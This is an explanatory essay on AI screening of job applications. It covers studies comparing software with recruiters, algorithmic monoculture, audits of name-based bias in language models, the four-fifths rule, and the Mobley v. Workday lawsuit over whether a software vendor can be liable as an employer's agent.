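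An employer therefore can't assume that a screening tool is accurate just because it uses a language model, and should test the particular model, question and pass mark on its own vacancies. But none of these three studies tested recruiters the same way, so they can't show whether software wrongly rejects more applicants than people do.

### Comparisons with recruiters

The best evidence on that comes from an experiment at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers, reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020). The company trained a model on four years of past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The model then scored about 40,000 new applications and approved the roughly 800 with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, and the other half went to the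 company's human screeners as usual. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

The random draw let Cowgill estimate what happened to applicants whom the model approved but the screeners would have rejected. They were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than applicants whom both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many lacked a degree from an elite college, previous experience or a referral from an employee. The screeners had been wrongly rejecting good applicants, and the software identified some of them.

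This is strong evidence against the idea that a human reader is always safer, but the software in this experiment never rejected anybody. Applicants whom it did not approve still went to the human screeners. The experiment therefore supports using software to give applicants an extra chance, but gives much less evidence about software that moves people to a reject folder. Unlike most graduate schemes, the company also had no fixed number of posts and wanted every qualified engineer it could find, so an extra suitable applicant didn't take anyone's place.

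Li and colleagues compared recruiters with software at a large American company, using 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs between 2016 and 2019. The recruiters had already chosen whom to interview, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if software had chosen instead. Of the applicants the recruiters chose, 10% were hired. The researchers estimated that this would have been 32% with a model that picked the applicants most likely to be hired.

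Nobody knows how an applicant who wasn't interviewed would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues estimated this from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimate works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. That is plausible here, because they worked from the same online applications and never met the applicants. Among the people interviewed, the software's scores predicted who got the job, and the recruiters' preferences hardly did. The recruiters could still have been useful if they had weeded out hopeless applicants before the interview stage. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better at interview than those who got past lenient ones, so the strict recruiters' extra rejections don't seem to have improved the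 choice of whom to interview.

The main weakness is that Li and colleagues count an applicant as good if the company hired them. They had job ratings and promotions for only a small group of employees, and these supported the same conclusion only weakly.

Li and colleagues also tested a possible answer to the fear that software overlooks unusual people. A second model raised the scores of applicants whose chances were uncertain, usually because the company had little experience of people like them. An estimated 27% of the applicants it chose would have got the job, slightly fewer than with the ordinary model but far more than with the recruiters. The two models also differed greatly in how many Black and Hispanic applicants they chose. Li and colleagues found no reports of any firm using this method to hire, so applicants with unusual careers can't count on it.

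Both studies used models trained on thousands of an employer's past decisions and their results. A language model that grades a CV against a job description has no such records to learn from, so the older technology's good results don't necessarily apply to it. The CV may also limit what any reader can learn about a candidate. In *Better Together* (2025), 46% of the candidates whom recruiters shortlisted passed a later blind interview when the recruiters had seen a report from an AI interview, compared with 29% when they had only the CV and its score.

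The claim that AI screening makes more false rejections than a hurried recruiter does is therefore doubtful when the software has learned from real results. Nobody has published a comparable field experiment on the language-model tools that many employers are now buying, so the claim could be true of them. An employer could check its own software without waiting for one, by having a recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs. In the worked example, the software rejects 425 applicants, 20 of them suitable. A recruiter who read 100 of the rejected CVs, chosen at random, would come across about five suitable people and recognise about four. At three minutes per CV, this would take five hours.

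### Rejection by every employer

A false rejection does more harm if every employer makes the same mistake. Suppose ten employers each have an 80% chance of rejecting an applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all rely on one shared tool that always gives the same answer, the chance is 80%.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled it mathematically with two firms that hire in random order, each choosing the person it ranks highest among those still available. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that both share. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other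 does, yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had kept their own evaluators. This happens because separate evaluators make different mistakes, so the second firm can hire a good applicant whom the first overlooked, whereas firms that share a ranking overlook the same person.

This might happen even when employers buy different products. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that tools which share components will tend to reject the same people. This hypothesis matters more now that a software company can build a screening tool on a rented language model. If two rival products send CVs to the same OpenAI model, their decisions are probably not fully independent.

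Employers can reply that they configure the tools differently, since a bank and a warehouse look for different things. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants through short online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, so employers did influence what the software looked for. Employers usually rejected applicants whom the model did not recommend.

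On average, the models turned down 42% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If every position had turned down exactly 42% and decided independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful calculation with each position's actual rate, and still found more applicants without any recommendation than independence would produce. On the other hand, a single model shared by all ten positions would have turned down 42% of applicants everywhere, and the real figure was 4%. (Only 522 people applied for ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people.)

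The employers' reply is therefore partly right. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But training the models separately did not make their decisions independent. An applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In addition, 42 of the models each served more than one company.

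This doesn't show that the repeated rejections were mistaken. Ten careful recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the same weak applicant, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. They point out that an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. But that experiment used applications designed to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for every company to turn down. The pymetrics result may also not apply to CV screening, because pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, whereas applicants can rewrite their CVs at any time.

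Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, challenge the worry about exclusion more directly by pointing out that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 end up without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Once the first employer hires the top-ranked person, the runner-up is at the top of the next employer's list. The 80% figure assumes that every employer keeps the same standard no matter who has already found work. That assumption is reasonable for one month's applications, but not for a whole labour market over a year.

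Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on both of the Bommasani papers, argues that applicants also lose something when no person at any firm considers them. She proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that getting past the software is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. Most applicants would probably agree. Language models already add some randomness by accident, as in Privacy International's test with identical CVs, so an applicant who narrowly fails at one employer might pass at the next. But randomness is a poor way to correct mistakes, since it can just as easily turn a deserved pass into a fail.

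Their point about the number of jobs doesn't answer the objection about false rejections, which is about who goes without a job, not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan accept a version of this, and are more convinced by the argument that a variety of independent evaluators will together pick better people than one evaluator of the same quality. They suggest averaging the scores of several algorithms, which could do as well as using the algorithms separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

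Suppose the 500 people in the worked example all apply to ten firms. If a recruiter at each firm reads 100 applications at random, a suitable applicant has a 16% chance of making each shortlist and about a 17% chance (0.84¹⁰) of missing all ten. About 9 of the 50 suitable applicants would therefore never be shortlisted. If all ten firms use the same software with the same settings, suitable applicants fill 300 shortlist places instead of 80, but the same 30 people fill them every time. The other 20 are never shortlisted, which is more than twice as many as with the recruiters. If the ten firms used equally accurate software whose mistakes were independent, each suitable applicant's chance of missing every shortlist would be about 1 in 10,000.

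## The objection that the software discriminates

If most of the 20 suitable applicants whom the software misses in the worked example are women, or are over 55, the employer has a problem beyond the tool's inaccuracy, because most of the mistakes affect one group. People who complain that AI screening discriminates may mean that the software treats applicants differently because of a trait such as sex or race, that it uses something else on the CV as a proxy for that trait, or that it rejects one group more often even though its rules are neutral. Testing one of these claims may provide no evidence about the others.

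### How software comes to discriminate

Software treats men and women differently if it would give the same CV a lower score with a woman's name at the top. A model trained on past hiring can learn to do this when the records include each applicant's sex and the earlier recruiters preferred men. The software company can prevent it by deleting the column for sex before training. A language model has no such column, but it bases its score on all the text it receives, including the name, and it has learned from writing in which some names appear more often alongside some jobs. Its developer then trains it further to behave in approved ways, which can weaken, remove or reverse a preference.

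Deleting the name or the column leaves the substitutes. Career gaps are more common among women, because more women stop work to look after children. A postcode can indicate ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated, and someone who took a first degree in 1989 is probably in their late fifties. If earlier recruiters turned down older applicants, a trained model that never receives anyone's age can learn to mark down early graduation years instead. Language models can also pick up on memberships, pronouns and turns of phrase. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked four models to identify the background of invented applicants. For Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time. (These CVs contained a name, affiliations and sometimes a language, so most real ones would be harder.)

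Substitutes for protected traits are difficult to judge because some are also relevant to the job. A nurse who has spent ten years away from hospitals may need retraining, whatever the reason for the absence. Scoring applicants by postcode is much harder to justify.

A rule can also reject one group more often without referring to it. An employer that requires seven years' continuous experience will reject women more often than men if fewer of its female applicants have it. A trained model or a language model will reproduce this difference if it measures experience accurately. The legal term is disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool looks neutral but rejects one protected group more often, whether or not anyone intended it. Many uses of substitutes also count as disparate impact. British law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

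In the United States, an employer can defend a selection method that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This defence depends on whether high match scores predict good work, so an employer who has never checked will struggle to make it.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual American test for disparate impact comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. Under the guidelines in EEOC (1978), if the pass rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the difference generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact".

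Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 200 applicants in one group (30%) and 21 of 100 in another (21%). The ratio of the two rates is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If it had passed 24 of the 100, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The rule is unreliable for small employers. If 6 of 20 applicants in one group pass (30%) and 2 of 10 in the other do (20%), the ratio is 0.67, which is a clear failure. If one more person in the smaller group passes, both rates are 30% and the ratio is 1. Even in the example with 300 applicants, a tool with no tendency to favour either group would produce a gap of nine points or more by chance about one time in ten. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant.

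They also say that a difference small enough to pass the four-fifths rule can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If 10,000 people in each group apply, and 30% of one group and 27% of the other pass, the ratio is 0.90, well above four-fifths. But chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times, and 300 more people in the second group would have passed at the higher rate.

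How serious a gap is also depends on how many people pass. If the higher pass rate is p and the gap is g, the ratio is 1 − g/p, which falls below 0.80 when p is less than five times g. A three-point gap therefore fails whenever the higher pass rate is under 15%:

| Higher pass rate | Lower pass rate | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 0.90 | Passes |
| 15% | 12% | 0.80 | Borderline |
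| 10% | 7% | 0.70 | Fails |
| 5% | 2% | 0.40 | Fails |

At a 5% pass rate, applicants in the less favoured group are less than half as likely to pass as other applicants. This matters for AI screening because employers mostly want it for popular jobs, where few applicants can pass.

Under the guidelines, agencies usually look at the whole hiring process first and leave the separate stages alone if the final result is balanced. In the example with 300 applicants, the employer might hire 10 of the 60 people who passed in the larger group and 5 of the 21 in the smaller one. That is 5% of all applicants in each group, so the agencies would normally ignore the screening stage, although applicants rejected there would not benefit from the final balance. The guidelines also warn that evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking people by the same score. An employer might be able to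 show that applicants who score below 40% do badly in the job, but not that those who score 82% do better than those who score 78%.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how Title VII, the main American statute on job discrimination, may apply to AI selection tools. The agency now plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, and the Justice Department considers its guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, but the statute's own provisions on disparate impact remain in force, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.

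### What paired audits can detect

Investigators need an employer's records to apply the four-fifths rule, and outsiders rarely see them. Researchers therefore rely on paired audits, in which they submit applications that differ only in one trait, such as the name, and compare the results. If CVs with White-sounding names do better over thousands of pairs, the names must be responsible, because the qualifications are the same.

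A name audit compares CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, so it can't detect the disparate impact of a rule about experience. The men and women who apply for a real job may differ in experience, so a tool could pass every name audit and still reject far more women than men.

The best-known early results for AI come from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 tests of three embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can rank CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job advert. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases, though the remaining cases did not necessarily all favour men, since a test can also find no difference. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work among the studies in which candidates with White-associated names often ranked above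 those with Black-sounding ones. These findings may still apply to employers who use such models to search CVs, but they are a poor guide to a current language model that reads a CV and writes a verdict.

### The audit of fourteen models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) reported a much larger test of language models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. A second test compared male and female names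 in 48,048 pairs.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, passed White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but these differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference.

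The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve newer models in this test favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, showed no clear difference.

The claim that AI screening prefers White men therefore no longer describes how language models generally respond to names. But most of the models still gave different results for different names, which is as unfair to a White man who loses an interview as it would be to a Black woman. Gao and colleagues also consider a preference in either direction unacceptable.

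On race, every model would easily meet the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B passed 42% of candidates overall, so its rates for the two racial groups were roughly 43.5% and 40.5%, a ratio of 0.93. On sex, one model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, appears to fall just short. It passed about 25% of candidates, and its gap of 5.80 points implies rates of roughly 28% for women and 22% for men, a ratio of 0.79.

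Nobody should assume that the three-point gap would remain three points if the model passed only 5% of candidates. The models passed very different shares, from 13% to 91% in the race test, and the strictest of them, GPT-oss-120b, had a gap of just 0.16 points. (The same model passed 45% in the test of male and female names, although the instructions were the same and the candidates similar. Gao and colleagues don't explain why.)

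Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models away from the prejudices in their source text and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from a pro-White gap in 2023 to a small pro-Black one in 2024 and no clear gap in 2026. But Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their findings about the older generation all come from a single model. The move towards neutrality is not universal either, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

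The test was also simpler than real screening. The models received the employer, job title, location and date of each advert but no description of the work, and had to answer in one word. Realistic detail may matter a great deal. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Black and female candidates then gained an advantage of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. A 12-point gap would fail the four-fifths rule if the favoured group's pass rate were below 60%.

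Combining groups can also hide differences. In another experiment that Keita and colleagues describe, An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs. It gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. An audit that compares all Black names with all White names could miss the lower scores for Black men, because the higher scores for Black women would offset them.

### Identity cues and pay

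Keita and colleagues varied more than the name, and found an advantage for men. They took 2,484 anonymous CVs and wrote twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name and title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models, prompted to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert trained in fairness, then estimated a salary for each version.

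Every model gave the male versions the higher average estimate in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This appears to contradict the audit of fourteen models, in which newer models mostly preferred women.

The descriptive words explain part of the difference. In another experiment, with 300 CVs and four models, Keita and colleagues paired male names with the "female" wording and female names with the "male" wording. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.03% to 2.85%. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap.

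Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In the audit, it passed female names 1.85 points more often. In the salary study, acting as an ordinary recruiter, it gave the male versions $899 more, but male names brought no significant advantage when the wording was held constant. The two results are compatible because the salary gap came from the adjectives and job descriptions. The gap is therefore a case of substitution, and removing names from the CVs would not have prevented it. However, some of the "male" phrases, such as "business leader", could describe relevant experience, so a higher estimate for them isn't necessarily unfair.

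The results do conflict for DeepSeek's model, which favoured women by 2.12 points in the audit but, in the role of ordinary recruiter, estimated 1.47% higher pay for a male name with the same wording. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A model that estimates pay may reproduce the pay gap in the figures it learned from, while its developer may have trained it not to prefer men when choosing whom to interview. Neither study tested this explanation. An employer who uses one model for both tasks could interview slightly more women but offer them slightly lower pay than men.

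Race affected the salary estimates less consistently. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American versions lowest. But the models classified the White versions as White only 8% of the time and mostly labeled their race as impossible to determine, so it is unclear whether race caused the White versions' low ranking.

### When no group loses on average

Nghiem and colleagues studied the use of language models to write short summaries that recruiters read instead of CVs. Four models produced nearly a million summaries of invented CVs. Each CV had eight versions that differed only in the name, which indicated race and sex. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth assessing how well the candidate suited the job.

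Changing the candidate's name hardly changed the facts and usually had little effect on the assessment, but in a minority of cases the assessment changed a lot. One model, describing the same candidate for a chief executive's job, wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase reads like something the candidate has done, rather than something the candidate could do.

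The researchers then had two language models score the candidates from 1 to 10. When the models read the CVs, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentences, this pattern disappeared or became negligible, but scores for the same candidate varied more. The share of candidates whose eight versions differed by at least two points rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with one model and from 8.1% to 20.6% with the other. With full summaries, which are closer to what an employer would use, the shares were 5.9% and 8.3%, about the same as with the CVs. The risk is therefore greatest for an employer who relies on a one-sentence assessment.

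Comparing group averages would miss this kind of fault if a name helped some candidates and hurt equally many others. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates would pass only with a White-sounding name and another 10 only with a Black-sounding one. Both names would have the same pass rate, so the four-fifths ratio would be 1, even though the name decided the result for 20 people.

Something similar appears in the audit of fourteen models. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name 1,382 times and the Black name 1,421 times. Since it passed only 13% of candidates, this means that for nearly half of those it passed, it rejected an otherwise identical candidate with the other name. It is unclear whether the names caused all of these differences, because Gao and colleagues did not report how often the model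 changed its answer when the name stayed the same.

Nghiem and colleagues ran each version twice. Where changing the name produced an unusually large change, two runs with the same name also differed by an unusually large amount in 72% to 88% of cases. The large changes between names therefore occurred mostly where results were already unstable. The varying scores that Privacy International got for identical CVs may reflect the same instability. An employer could score each CV twice and give a recruiter the ones whose scores differ widely, without needing to know anyone's race or sex.

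Whether unstable scores count as discrimination depends partly on the definition. No group does worse, so there is no disparate impact. But an applicant who would have passed under another name has still lost an interview for a reason unrelated to the job, and will probably feel wronged even though someone else gained one the same way.

### Age and disability

Name audits reveal little about age discrimination, because a first name is a weak clue to age and researchers usually hold age constant. The audit of fourteen models gave both candidates in each pair the same age, and the salary study gave all twelve versions of a CV the same age band, so neither tested whether the software treats older applicants differently. Older applicants are among those suing the software company Workday. The four-fifths rule doesn't directly cover age claims, because the 1978 guidelines exclude the federal laws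 on age and disability.

Researchers could run a paired audit for age by keeping the last ten years of a CV the same and changing only the graduation year and the number of earlier jobs. But earlier jobs also add experience, so a fair test would need a job for which the extra experience makes no difference, or an older applicant who had spent those years in unrelated work.

There is some direct evidence of bias against disabled applicants. Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related awards to an otherwise identical CV, and GPT-4 ranked it lower, according to Keita and colleagues, though an award should help an applicant if it has any effect. The model showed less bias when customised with instructions about diversity and inclusion. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the change in how newer models respond to Black and female names may not extend to disability.

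Comparing pass rates is also a poor way to detect disability discrimination. Many disabled applicants don't tell the employer about their disability, and the conditions of those who do vary widely. A tool could reject nearly everyone who had a long gap in employment for medical treatment but accept most other disabled applicants, and the overall pass rate for disabled applicants might look normal.

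### The comparison with human recruiters

Supporters of AI screening can reply that recruiters discriminate too, and field experiments give strong evidence of this. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Gao and colleagues report that White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5% rate for Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) tested large American firms in the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues cited on repeated rejection. Distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita and colleagues, while Gao and colleagues give a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

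Recruiters also discriminate outside the United States, and not only by race. Keita and colleagues cite a review by Quillian and Midtbøen (2021) of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination and little change over time. They also cite Lippens and colleagues (2023), who combined nearly all such experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and found that discrimination against disabled and older candidates was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. If employers replace software with recruiters to protect these applicants from discrimination, the applicants may well be no better off.

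Comparing the gaps in percentage points is misleading, though, because employers contact a far smaller share of candidates than the models pass. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment, but the model passed 91% of candidates. Employers in Boston and Chicago contacted about 6.5% of applicants in one racial group and 9.7% in the other, which gives a four-fifths ratio of 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same gap in points, in the opposite direction, but a ratio of 0.93. By this measure, the employers discriminated by race much more than any of the fourteen models did.

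Even the ratio is an incomplete comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones, which made the Black-named candidates about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Yet its ratio on race was about 0.98, close to parity. For a tool that removes only the weakest applicants, the rejection rates give a better idea of the harm.

The field experiments also measured whether an employer made contact, not what a recruiter thought of the CV. Some large firms may already have used software to filter or rank the applications, so the results may not be a purely human baseline. Employers also don't normally choose between software alone and a recruiter alone. If a recruiter works from a ranked list, their combined result is what matters, because the recruiter may correct the software's bias, add to it or follow it.

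A fair comparison would give the same applications for the same vacancies to recruiters with the software and to recruiters without it, and require both to pass the same number. It would include real applicants as well as matched pairs, because disparate impact can be measured only among real applicants. It would also interview some of the rejected applicants, as Cowgill's experiment did with people whom the human screeners would have turned down. Without those interviews, nobody could tell whether a difference between groups came from unfair treatment or from a difference in job-relevant qualifications.

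A single employer would find it hard to run this test on its recruiters. To have a good chance of detecting a three-point gap at a 30% pass rate, it would need about 3,500 CVs with each kind of name. At 31 seconds per CV, the reading would take 60 hours, and the recruiters would probably notice that the CVs were invented. The employer can run all 7,000 CVs through software without taking up recruiters' time, and can repeat the test whenever the software company changes the model.

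The best fairness argument for software is that an employer can measure its bias before it affects an applicant, then change the settings or choose another product. As with accuracy, this argument only holds for employers who test their own tool instead of relying on somebody else's audit.

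## Who is responsible for a rejection, the employer or the software company

Employers can test their screening software for bias, but an applicant who suspects the software was never tested has to work out whom to blame. Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job that attracts 500 applications, and the software ranks her 300th. The employer can say that it never considered her age and only read the list from the top. The software company can say that it rejected nobody, because the employer decided where to stop reading. Both may be telling the truth, and if a court accepted both answers, nobody would be held responsible for the rejection.

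Under American law, an employer is responsible for how it selects people even if it bought the method from another company, and an applicant who claims disparate impact doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. It is less clear whether the software company is responsible too.

The question of who is responsible matters most to people whom many employers have rejected. Suppose a tool passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 27% of older ones, and 100 firms each use it on 100 people from each group. The expected gap at any one firm is three people, which could easily be chance, so an applicant who sued that firm would struggle to prove discrimination. Across all the firms, the expected gap is 300 people out of 10,000 in each group, which is far too large to be chance. But the combined figures help an applicant only if the law allows a claim against the company that supplied all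 100 firms and the tool works in much the same way at each one.

### When a software company is an employer's agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. The main federal laws against discrimination in hiring, which cover race, sex, disability, and age from 40 up, define an "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. The leading case on AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a lawsuit against a company that sells personnel software to large employers. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco who is hearing the case, ruled that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer has handed it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview (Lin, 2024).

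Not all software meets this test. Lin gave the example of an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff. The company that made the spreadsheet software would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. A knockout question about work permits is like the spreadsheet, while a match score from the software company's own model is more like a recommendation. A "fit" score for which the recruiter sets the weights is somewhere in between, and courts have not yet decided how to treat it.

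At a hearing, Lin asked about software that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the software company knows this but the employers don't. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be accused of intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in such a case.

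Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and that the statutes cover outside firms separately, as "employment agencies". Lin replied that the two terms cover different work, because an employment agency finds candidates for an employer, whereas an agent can take over part of the employer's own selection. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. Workday also relied on an earlier appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. But that court wanted to protect people with limited resources, and it expected employers to control their own staff. Neither reason applies to a large software company whose customers, according to the lawsuit, do not tightly control its tools.

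This is a convincing reading of the statutes, but it doesn't settle how much of the decision a particular employer delegated to the software. An employer who ignores the scores and reads all 500 CVs has delegated none of it, while one who reads only the top 60 has let the software do most of the initial screening. Workday has based much of its later defence on this difference.

### Derek Mobley's applications

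Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a reader or a model could infer his race, sex and approximate age. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. One was a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Some employers also required personality tests, which he says people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on.

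Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021. It dismissed his complaint in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and he sued Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 because it did not adequately explain how Workday was an agent or which practice caused the harm. Mobley added detail, and in July she let him proceed with claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

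At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case. Lin relied on the number and timing of the rejections, neither of which would prove much at a trial. Fixed rules, as well as AI, can reject applications at night. As for the number, the plaintiffs say that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had that average chance, independently of the others, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. With a 3% chance each time, it would be about 1 in 20, and with a 1% chance, more than 1 in 3. So many people apply to Workday's customers that some would be rejected 100 times through bad luck alone, and those people are more likely than most to sue.

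### One lawsuit for thousands of applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group, called a collective, as people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform after 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

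Workday replied that the group had no members, because its software doesn't recommend anyone. But one feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" could count as denying a recommendation. She left the two sides to discuss whether anything else below "strong" should count as well.

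Workday also argued that the applicants had too little in common, since employers choose whether to turn on the AI features and applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that the definition already excludes people whose applications never went through the AI. The others all raise the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40. They don't need to show that they were qualified to ask for a change to the software, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still affect who receives compensation. When Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, Lin wrote that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

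The standard for this ruling was low, and its only direct effect was that applicants would receive a notice about the case. The court did not find that the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have since joined the case.

In January 2026 Workday challenged the age claim itself. The clause of the age statute that supports disparate-impact claims mentions only employees, while the matching clause in the statute on race and sex also mentions applicants. Two federal appeals courts have therefore held that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims about age, and Workday cited those rulings, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. Lin disagreed in March. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thinks commentators made too much of the order, and describes its effect as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In July Lin refused to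 let Workday appeal immediately, because an appeal would not end the case sooner, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The issue could therefore return after years of litigation. If the appeals court for California then sides with the other two, the federal age claim will fail for all 15,000 people, regardless of how the software treated them.

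### The California ruling

California's civil rights law gives the plaintiffs another way to hold Workday liable. On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled, over Workday's objection, that the law can protect people who live in other states and apply for jobs there, because Workday allegedly designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin relied on a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court. Under that decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in a regulated activity, so under California law the plaintiffs don't first have to prove a case against each of Workday's customers.

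For someone rejected by 40 employers in 15 states, this could matter more than the 2024 ruling. California law could apply to all 40 rejections, and the applicant would not have to show that each employer broke the law. The applicant would still have to prove that the software discriminated.

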